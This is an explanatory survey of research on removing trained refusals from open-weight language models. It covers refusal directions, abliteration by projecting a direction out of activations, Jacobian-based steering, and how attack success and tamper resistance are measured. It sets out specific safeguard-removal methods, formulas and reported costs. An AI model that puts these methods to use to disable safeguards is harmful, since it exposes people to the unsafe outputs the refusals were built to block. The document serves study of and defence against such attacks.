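# Simple models of a neural network's internals as tools for removing its safeguards, and the defences against them

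## What open weights change about safeguards

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the network on examples. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and, for some releases, OpenAI, publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model. A model released this way is called an open-weight model.

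Developers usually build safeguards into a chat model before release to stop it from helping with harmful requests. In practice, these safeguards are mostly trained refusals, such as declining to give a recipe for poison. Anyone who has the model's weights can try to switch refusal off, and a crude approximation of how the network works is often enough to do it. Researchers have measured how well such approximations work and have tried to build refusals that withstand attacks based on them.

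### The parts of a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes at one layer for a piece of text are called its activations at that layer. gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, has about 117 billion parameters and 36 layers, and passes a list of 2,880 numbers per token from each layer to the next, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

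Each layer reads the token's list of numbers, computes a correction and adds it to the list. The list at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting values and everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

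Training relies on gradients. For a given example, software calculates the error in the model's prediction and then, for every weight, how much that error would change if the weight moved slightly. The list of those sensitivities is the gradient, and one training step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. The same calculation can measure other effects, such as how a small change in one activation would change the probability of the word "Sorry". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of new examples.

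### How a chat model comes to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict trillions of tokens of text and acquires most of its knowledge, including any dangerous material in the text. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such knowledge is hard to remove. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations, or scores its replies and adjusts the weights to make better replies more likely. Some of the examples are harmful requests that the model should refuse. Training on these changes when the model uses its knowledge of chemistry, for example, but leaves most of that knowledge in place.

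Developers can also reduce the amount of dangerous material in the training data before they train a model to refuse. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the pretraining data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Refusal training traditionally treats each request as either safe or unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes training on the safety of the reply instead, so that the model gives as much help as the policy allows. Both methods store the safeguard in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

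There is good evidence that refusal can depend largely on the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested small chat models on 330 harmful instructions and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The pretrained version of the same model, which had never learned to refuse, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time. When they supplied the opening words of a refusal for it to continue, that share fell to as low as 2.1% with the most effective opening. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

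One explanation for why safeguards mostly affect the first few words of a reply is that ordinary training doesn't reward anything deeper. People who write example replies do not begin with harmful advice and then change their minds, and a model that always opens with an apology is never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. Because the safeguards are so shallow, a little retraining can largely remove them. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

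Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, reached a similar view from different evidence. They gave two chat models 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions and counted the first five words of each reply. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to ordinary instructions and over 20% of replies to harmful ones, rising to about half for Llama-3-8B. They also trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal and, in a separate run, with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. It learned both almost perfectly within roughly 100 steps, which suggests that it was memorising a string in each case. Training on replies tailored to each request held up better under further training, but still poorly. On one Mistral model, further training on harmless material raised the share of harmful replies from 10.5% to 70.1%, and every alternative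 they tried ended with a higher share.

These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the training method matters as well as the size. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three post-training methods on three models and found that training on written reasoning about why a request is unsafe produces a distinct kind of refusal computation. None of the methods achieved all three of their goals: refusal spread beyond a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that a developer can still correct with small edits.

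### Hosted and downloaded models

The user of a hosted model sends text to a provider and gets text back. The provider can filter both, limit the number of requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) left proprietary models out of its tests partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. The nonprofit Far.ai still found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that defeat refusal across many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported. But a provider can patch or withdraw a hosted model. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

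A developer who publishes a model's weights loses those options. Anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable the filters that ship with them, as Casper and colleagues note, and nobody can recall the copies. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it stated that determined attackers could fine-tune away the refusals and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the open-weight developer Z.AI, notes that after release the developer cannot observe how people use the model or trace misuse to its source. One person's modified copy can also serve many others who lack the skill to make it.

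A defence for open weights has to withstand a powerful attacker. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on one of the newer defences, assumes that the attacker has the weights, a set of harmful and harmless requests, and unlimited computing time offline. The attacker can read every activation, compute any gradient, alter any weight, and discard failed attempts without anyone seeing them. The defender acts only once, before release, and never learns which requests the attacker will use.

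With unlimited attempts, even a small chance of success per attempt matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, 100 times each, without any tricks. An automatic judge marked at least one reply as harmful for half of the requests.

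Tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to weights or activations, is therefore a matter of how much effort and how many resources an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more difficult. Researchers disagree about how difficult it already is. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models require so much hardware and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Their argument is stronger for retraining a model than for running one, since gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. It is weakest for methods that avoid retraining.

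A company that fine-tunes an open model on harmless customer data can weaken its refusals without meaning to or noticing. Open weights also have benefits: much of the research on how refusal works needs them, and Tse and colleagues list outside auditing, local handling of private data and adaptation to neglected languages. The harm from a failed safeguard grows as models become more capable, however. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

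### Cheap models of the target

The simplest approximation of a network for removing refusal is one direction in its activation space. This refusal direction is the average of the activations over requests that the model refuses minus the average over requests that it answers. For example, if activations held two numbers instead of 2,880, and averaged (3, 1) for answered requests and (3, 5) for refused ones, the difference would be (0, 4), which points along the second number. Direction removal deletes the part of the activations that lies along this direction, so a new harmful request at (2, 6) becomes (2, 0). If later layers relied on the second number to trigger a refusal, that trigger is gone, but the first number and whatever it encodes about the subject remain. Experiments since 2024 have found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one such direction. Writing the removal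 permanently into the weights is commonly called abliteration.

A local linear approximation uses gradients to predict how a change affects a network's output near a particular input. The predicted output is the old output plus the gradient times the change. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above 0, the score is currently 2, and the gradient predicts that the score will fall by 4 for each unit increase in a certain activation. The approximation then predicts that increasing the activation by 0.5 will bring the score down to 0. Because the real network is not linear, the prediction may fail for larger changes.

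A surrogate model is one that someone studies in place of the real target because it takes less compute or is easier to access. It may be a smaller model from the same family, or only some of the target's own layers. Transfer means that something found on one model also works on another. Someone with a very large open model may use a surrogate to save compute, while someone studying a hosted model may use an open-weight surrogate to get gradients, which the provider keeps private. Published weights can therefore affect the safety of models whose weights are unpublished.

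All of these methods look for a minimal perturbation, the smallest change that turns a refusal into an answer. The measure of size depends on what is changed. For an input, it may be the number of characters or tokens that differ. For activations, it is usually the length of the change, which was 6 in the two-number example. For weights, it may be the total size of the edit, the number of training steps, or the number of independent directions that the edit affects. An edit can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, removing one direction affects the fewest possible independent directions, but it alters every part of the network that writes to the residual stream. A small change is attractive because it takes little compute and is less likely to damage the model's other abilities.

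### Measuring refusal, harm and usefulness

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complied with, according to a judge. The oldest judge is keyword matching, which counts a reply as compliance if it contains no phrase from a list such as "I cannot". Trained judges are language models or classifiers that label a reply as harmful or safe. Graded evaluators give a score. Many later papers use the scheme from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which gives any refusal 0 and rates other replies from 1 to 5 on how specific (s) and how convincing (c) they are. The score for those replies is (s + c − 2) / 8, which runs from 0 to 1.

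In an invented example, a user asks four versions of a model how to break into a neighbour's locked shed, and their replies can differ widely.

| Reply | Keyword matching | Judge of harmful content | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | refused | safe | 0 |
| "Lock the the shed of green lock shed" | complied | safe | 0 |
| "Sure, here is a complete guide to opening the shed," and nothing more | complied | often harmful | 0.25 (s = 1, c = 3) |
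| "I'm sorry, this is wrong," followed by a working method | refused | harmful | 1 (s = 5, c = 5) |

If a defence makes an attacked model give the second reply to everything, a judge of harmful content will put the attack success rate at 0%, while keyword matching will put it at 100%. In fact the model has stopped working, which a short quiz on ordinary subjects would reveal. Whether that is a failure depends on when it happens. A model that is already broken when its developer releases it is useless. If it breaks only after someone tampers with it, the defence has arguably worked, provided that the attacker cannot repair the damage with a little more training.

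Real measurements diverge almost as widely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, gave them to three models and scored the replies in several ways. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier 62.7%, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions 2.7%. They read 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which gives no help but contains no refusal phrase.

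Better judges also have faults. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. They tested nearly 20 measures on whether they ranked such replies above the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword methods scored 0.005 or less. Judges built on GPT-4o did better but overrated empty promises like the third reply in the table; one gave them an average of 0.961 out of 1, although it was instructed to treat them as safe. The best result, 0.823, came from an old technique that counts the words a reply shares with a reference answer.

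*A Coin Flip for Safety* checked automatic judges against 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. Another automatic judge had already flagged all the labelled replies as harmful, so the sample lacked plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The finding therefore applies to doubtful cases, which are the ones an attack with many attempts collects. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest, which samples a great many replies, came last after a correction for false alarms. The human labels also rest on a different definition from that of Yang and colleagues, so a reply that tries to comply but contains code that would not run counts as harmful in one study and as useless in the other.

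For these reasons, recent work pairs a harm score with a test of utility, which measures how well a model still does ordinary tasks after a defence or an attack. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies more with harmful requests and largely keeps its abilities. Their main results allow a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Without that limit, they obtained models whose replies looked harmful but which had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous. A model can do well on an exam and still evade questions or refuse harmless ones, so Brugere and colleagues also score coherence, directness and over-refusal. Four well-known defences that Hossain and colleagues compared had no standard evaluation in common, so the success rates in their original papers are a poor guide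 to which is strongest.

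## Theoretical grounds for using a linear model of a nonlinear network

Two of the simple models described so far, the refusal direction and the local linear approximation, treat part of a network as linear. In a linear system, doubling a change doubles its effect, and two changes made together have the sum of their separate effects. Language models are not linear, so treating part of one as linear needs a justification. Researchers offer two justifications and often conflate them. The first is about how a network's output responds to small changes, and the second is about how a network encodes concepts. The first comes from work on image classifiers.

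### Small changes that add up

In the early 2010s, researchers found that image classifiers mislabel some pictures after changes too slight for a person to notice. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to them because they behave too linearly. A common guess until then had been that deep networks are so nonlinear that they behave erratically between training examples.

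The argument starts with a purely linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε and wants to lower the output as much as possible. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, so that every change reduces the output. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, the output falls by ε × m × n. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 to each input, it falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, nobody would see the difference in any one pixel. But if the model labels an image "cat" whenever its output is above 0, an image whose output was 0.8 now has an output of −0.2 and is no longer labelled "cat".

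How far the output shifts depends heavily on the direction of the change. If the attacker moved each of the 1,000 inputs up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel and the output would typically shift by about 0.03. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with its square root, so the gap between them widens as inputs are added.

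Goodfellow and his co-authors expected the same to hold for neural networks, since designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. One common component, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. To attack a network, the researchers used the sign of its gradient in place of the sign of the weights. On handwritten digits, they moved each pixel by 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits readable. A simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered images, and a deeper network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On small colour photographs, a change of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. On one larger photograph, a change of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, changed the GoogLeNet classifier's answer.

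Adding random noise to the training images was a poor substitute for training on gradient-based examples, as the argument implies. Two networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on noisy digits still mislabelled 86.2% and 90.4% of the images altered along the gradient. Training on gradient-based examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

More recent work supports the part of the argument about the number of inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three sets of pictures, each at four resolutions. Adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution rose. For one network design, tested on photographs of seeds, the mean squared change that fooled the network on 90% of images fell about tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. Several proofs that adversarial examples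 are unavoidable assume that each class of image is spread widely through the space of possible images, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a tiny and shrinking part of it. They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and data or from the way people build networks.

### What a first-order approximation predicts

For a network with many outputs, the counterpart of the gradient is the Jacobian, a table of numbers with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. If f is the network, x the current input, J the Jacobian at x and δ a change to the input, the local linear approximation from the previous section, also called a first-order approximation, becomes

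f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

The same formula works inside a network, with the activations at one layer as x and those at a later layer as the output.

The approximation is exact at x and gets worse with distance. For example, f(x) = x² has slope 2 at x = 1. For a step of 0.1, the approximation gives 1.2 and the true value is 1.21, an error of 0.01. For a step of 0.2, it gives 1.4 and the true value is 1.44, an error of 0.04. Doubling the step quadruples the error. For smooth functions, the error is at most ½L‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L measures how quickly the Jacobian varies. A network built from ReLUs instead consists of many exactly linear pieces joined at their edges, so the approximation has no error until the change crosses an edge.

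Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Router*, measured how far the approximation holds in three multimodal models, which take both images and text. They started from one artificial image pattern, moved it by increasing distances towards an ordinary picture, and compared the model's real features with those the Jacobian predicted. The relative error below is the length of the difference between the predicted and real features, divided by the length of the real features. A similarity of 1 means that the predicted and real features point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

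| Model | Error at distance 1 | Error at distance 10 | Error at distance 50 | Similarity at distance 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

The distance over which the approximation is accurate varies widely between models. In Qwen2.5-VL the error was already 0.21 at distance 0.1 and rose only to 0.40 at 0.5, whereas an error that grew with the square of the distance would have risen 25-fold. This suggests that the square rule stops holding before the shortest distance tested. As the distance grew, the predicted direction remained much more accurate than the predicted size. Two random lists of thousands of numbers have a similarity close to 0, so a similarity of 0.64 is still informative, and Li and colleagues conclude that at long range the approximation offers only "qualitative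 guidance". They started from a pattern designed to mislead the models, and the errors around an ordinary photograph may be different.

In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) changed the activations of text-only, GPT-2-style models completing sentences such as "The capital of Spain is". They compared the model's measured preference for "Madrid" over "London" with the gradient's prediction. Over the range they plotted, the deviation from a straight line mostly stayed below 20%, and the combined effect of two changes was roughly the sum of their separate effects. The error grew beyond that range, and the response at one of the example locations they plotted in the network departed strongly from the gradient's prediction.

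GPT-2 may be an unusually easy case. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open-weight models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. The correction grows stronger as the earlier layer's contribution grows. They suggest this is why people who steer a model by adding to its activations often have to add so much. A Jacobian that covers the later layers includes the correction, so the approximation can allow for it. But if the model cancels part of each addition, the addition has to be larger, which moves the activations further from the point where the approximation is accurate.

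A linear description that is exact at one input is not necessarily a good approximation near that input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a modified Jacobian that, for a given input, reproduces the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 to about one part in a million. The method treats some of the network's internal quantities as constants, which is like writing x² as x × x and freezing the first x at 1. The result is exact at x = 1, but at x = 1.2 it gives 1.2, further from the true 1.44 than the ordinary first-order estimate of 1.4.

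### Evidence against the linear account

If adversarial examples exist because networks are nearly linear, then a network should be nearly linear along the line from an image to its adversarial version. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, checked this on small image classifiers. Their method finds every point on a straight line between two inputs where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to another. They applied it to lines between test images and versions altered by the gradient-sign method, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

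The adversarial lines crossed many pieces. In a normally trained network they typically crossed more than the random lines did, with a median ratio of 1.36, though this was not true for about a quarter of the images. Crossing many pieces would not by itself refute the theory, because neighbouring pieces might have almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They found an average difference of more than 250%. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance. The robust networks were therefore more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that excessive linearity makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

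Researchers have proposed alternatives to the linear explanation for years. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews several, including Tanay and Griffin's 2016 argument that linearity is not sufficient. In their view, the boundary between two classes tilts so that it runs close to the data, along directions in which the data hardly vary.

The linear account is therefore weak as a general explanation of why networks are fragile. Its arithmetic still holds, though, and it fits the robust networks better than it first appears. A network can be very linear and still robust if it is also very flat, because the worst-case shift, ε × m × n, is proportional to the steepness m. If the weights in the earlier example shrank from 0.1 to 0.01, the same attack would move the output by 0.1 instead of 1.

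The gradient also remains a good guide to which direction to move in. The altered images that Sotoudeh and Thakur studied fooled the network even though the gradient changed so much along the way. To flip a decision, an attacker needs a direction that moves the output across a threshold, not a prediction of its final value. An attacker can also take a short step, recompute the gradient and step again, as gradient-guided searches over text do, so each prediction only has to hold over a short distance. For someone trying to remove a safeguard, a poor prediction doesn't matter much, because they can run the model to check whether the change worked.

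### Steering with a chain of local models

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses local linear models for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs, without altering its weights. Most steering methods add a fixed push at each layer without accounting for how later layers will change it. Skifstad, Yang and Chou treated the layers as successive moments in time and used each layer's Jacobian to predict how a push would carry forward. They then applied the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering that balances closeness to a target against the total size of the pushes. The target was a chosen strength for some feature, such as toxicity, along a direction obtained by subtracting average activations.

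Computing new Jacobians for every input would be slow, so the method computes one set in advance and reuses it. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar across inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the dominant parts of Jacobians from unrelated inputs reached a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1 in the early and late layers. The similarity was lower in the middle layers, at only around 0.5 even for closely related prompts. The method can tolerate the resulting errors because it measures the real activations at every layer and adjusts the next push accordingly. The theoretical bound on its error contains the same squared distance as the approximation described above.

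The results on ordinary behaviour were strong. In Llama-3-8B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 5.14% to 0.12%, with no loss on a general knowledge exam. Qwen-2.5-14B's score on a test of truthful and informative answers rose from 53% to 76%, although its exam score fell from about 79% to 72%.

Refusal was harder. Skifstad and colleagues steered five chat models on 104 harmful requests, counting refusals by keyword matching and compliance with a trained classifier. Refusals fell to zero in all five models, which by itself would have suggested complete success, but the compliance rate ranged from 14% to 86%. The lowest rate came from Gemma-2-9B, which had refused every request before steering. After steering, 89 of its 104 replies contained neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. They call this "benign non-refusal" and infer that the representations of non-refusal and compliance are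 "related but not interchangeable".

A linear model can fail here in two ways. It may mispredict the effect of an intervention, or it may predict the effect correctly but control the wrong quantity. The zero refusals suggest the second. For example, a model might have one internal score for declining and another for working out an answer. Driving the first to zero stops the refusal, but if the second stays low, the model writes something harmless instead. A more invasive version of the method raised compliance in Gemma-2-9B to 77%. Skifstad and his co-authors suspect that this version captured the relevant feature better, since the control method was the same. They did not test that explanation, and the figures come from a single run on one small set of requests.

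### Linear encoding and linear response

The feature direction in that study rests on a separate assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In an early example, networks learned a list of numbers for each word, and the difference between the lists for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. One reason to expect such a code is that networks consist largely of linear operations, which can easily read and write a direction. Capacity is not an obstacle, because the number of features that a network can store and read out linearly may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026).

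Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some represent numbers on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strong form of the hypothesis "almost certainly false", but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. The problem with the weak version is that no single failure can refute it.

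Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, the place in it, the feature and the dataset for each claim. The choice of feature alone can decide the result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear formula applied to the activations could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the formula instead had to tell which pieces belonged to the player about to move.

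Linear encoding and local linearity are independent. Suppose one activation records exactly how harmful a request is, and the model refuses whenever the value exceeds 3. The encoding is perfectly linear. But for a request at 6, the gradient of the decision is zero, so a local approximation predicts that changing the activation will do nothing, when in fact setting it to 0 ends the refusal. Conversely, when a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, its output can respond smoothly to small movements around the circle. A local approximation then works well at every point, although no single direction means "later in the week".

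Methods that remove safeguards by following gradients therefore need at least enough local linearity to find a direction. Deleting the refusal direction from a model's activations often changes them too much for a Jacobian to remain accurate. This method depends instead on the model encoding refusal along that direction and using it. Lee and colleagues stress that encoding and use are separate claims. A formula that reads a feature from the activations shows that the information is there, but the later layers might not use it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

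## Intervention experiments on the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They changed the activations of 13 open-weight chat models and measured how often the models refused. The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model, they found a direction 
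that mattered in both kinds of test: removing it largely ended refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Later researchers have obtained similar results in other chat models, but they disagree about how many directions are involved in refusal and what those directions represent.

### Deleting and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues calculated each candidate refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. The result, called a difference in means, is a vector whose length is the distance between the two averages. The calculation needs no gradients or examples of harmful replies.

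This procedure gave many candidate directions for each model because activations differ from place to place in a network. The team kept the candidate that did best on a separate set of requests. Deleting a good candidate reduced refusals and hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless requests, while adding it caused refusals. The team describes the result as an existence proof because they searched for a direction with these properties and found one in every model they tried.

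The final tests used new requests. In the removal test, the team deleted the direction from every activation while the models replied to 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The unmodified models had refused nearly all of these instructions, but deleting the direction sharply reduced refusals, and an automatic judge labelled many of the replies unsafe. In the addition test, the team added the difference in means to the activations while the models replied to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

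*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) describes addition as a test of whether a direction is sufficient to produce refusal, and removal as a test of whether it is necessary. Either test can mislead when used alone. Removing a direction might end refusals only because it damages the model, or because it stops the model from producing the word "I", with which many refusals begin. Arditi and colleagues restricted their search to avoid this second problem. Adding a direction might force refusals by a route that the model does not normally use. Similarly, a fire alarm's test button makes it sound, but disconnecting the button would not stop the alarm from responding to smoke. When the same direction passes both tests, the simplest explanation is that ordinary refusals depend on it.

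### Success rates and side effects

Arditi and colleagues estimate that making the deletion permanent in the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters costs under $5 in computing. They tested permanently changed models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own trained judge. By default, HarmBench includes each model's system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The table gives attack success rates with and without the system prompt.

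| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only tells it to be helpful. This difference in wording does not fully explain the gap, because the changed Qwen 7B still had a success rate of 75.5% with Llama 2's prompt. Across 12 system prompts, the success rate averaged 30.0% for the changed Llama-2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for the changed Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 models respond more strongly to system prompts in general.

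For open-weight models, the figures without a system prompt matter more, because whoever runs the model can leave the prompt out. The Llama 2 results still show that these models could refuse after the direction was removed, provided their instructions called for it.

The changed models kept most of their abilities. The team compared scores before and after the change on several standard tests, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Excluding the TruthfulQA test, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were Yi 34B and Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

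All 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points, and Yi 6B lost the most of any model, at 5.9 points. Many of the questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what the models learned to refuse. Asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B replied that there is no conclusive evidence that they are. The changed version called it "the eternal question" and offered possible reasons for official secrecy. The lower scores may therefore reflect the lost safeguard more than general damage, although later comparisons have found other side effects.

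Some of the replies that contained no refusal were harmless. When the team asked the modified Gemma 7B how to make a bomb, it answered with baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which is close to a recipe for a bath bomb. The team therefore used a judge of harmful content as well as keyword matching.

Arditi and colleagues list several limitations. The finding may not extend to models they did not test, especially larger and proprietary ones. Their method for choosing the direction relies on rules of thumb and is probably not the best available. They consider each of their coherence measures flawed in some way. They also do not know what the direction represents. They named it after its effect, but it could represent "harm", "danger" or something with no simple name.

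### Why zero is not a neutral value

A small example shows what deletion does to harmless text. Suppose activations hold two numbers, and average (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference in means is (4, 0). Dividing it by its length gives the direction r = (1, 0). To delete the direction from an activation x, one calculates

x′ = x − (r·x)r,

where r·x is the sum of the products of matching numbers. For the harmful average, r·x is 5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 5, so x′ is (5, 2) − (5, 0) = (0, 2). For the harmless average, r·x is 1, so x′ is (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2). This operation is called projection. The two averages now coincide, which is why later layers can no longer use this direction to tell the two kinds of request apart. But the harmless average has moved as well, from 1 to 0 along the first number, to a place where the model's activations may seldom lie.

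Two alternatives treat harmless text differently.

| Operation | Harmful average (5, 2) becomes | Harmless average (1, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the direction | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Subtract the difference in means | (1, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| Delete the direction, then restore the harmless average along it | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Subtraction moves harmful requests exactly to where harmless ones used to be, but it also moves harmless requests far from their usual place. Arditi and colleagues found that subtraction ended refusals about as well as deletion did, but worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text more. They tested Llama-3 8B on replies that the unmodified model had written to harmless requests. Its prediction error was 0.195 before any change, 0.213 after deletion and 0.441 after subtraction.

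Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, proposed the operation in the last row. They argue that plain deletion assumes, without justification, that zero means the absence of a concept. Typical activations can lie far from zero, and the usual level of a behaviour need not be none. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the harmless average along the direction. If m is the harmless average, the corrected operation is

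x′ = x − (r·x)r + (r·m)r.

In the example, r·m is 1, so the correction adds (1, 0) back. Harmful requests move to the harmless average, which stays where it was.

The same method can also induce refusal. After the correction, Marshall and colleagues add the difference in means multiplied by a number α. Setting α to 0 puts a request at the harmless average along the direction, and setting α to 1 puts the request at the harmful average, wherever it started. With plain addition, the result depends on the starting point. Adding (4, 0) raises the first number of the harmless average from 1 to 5, but raises that of the harmful average from 5 to 9.

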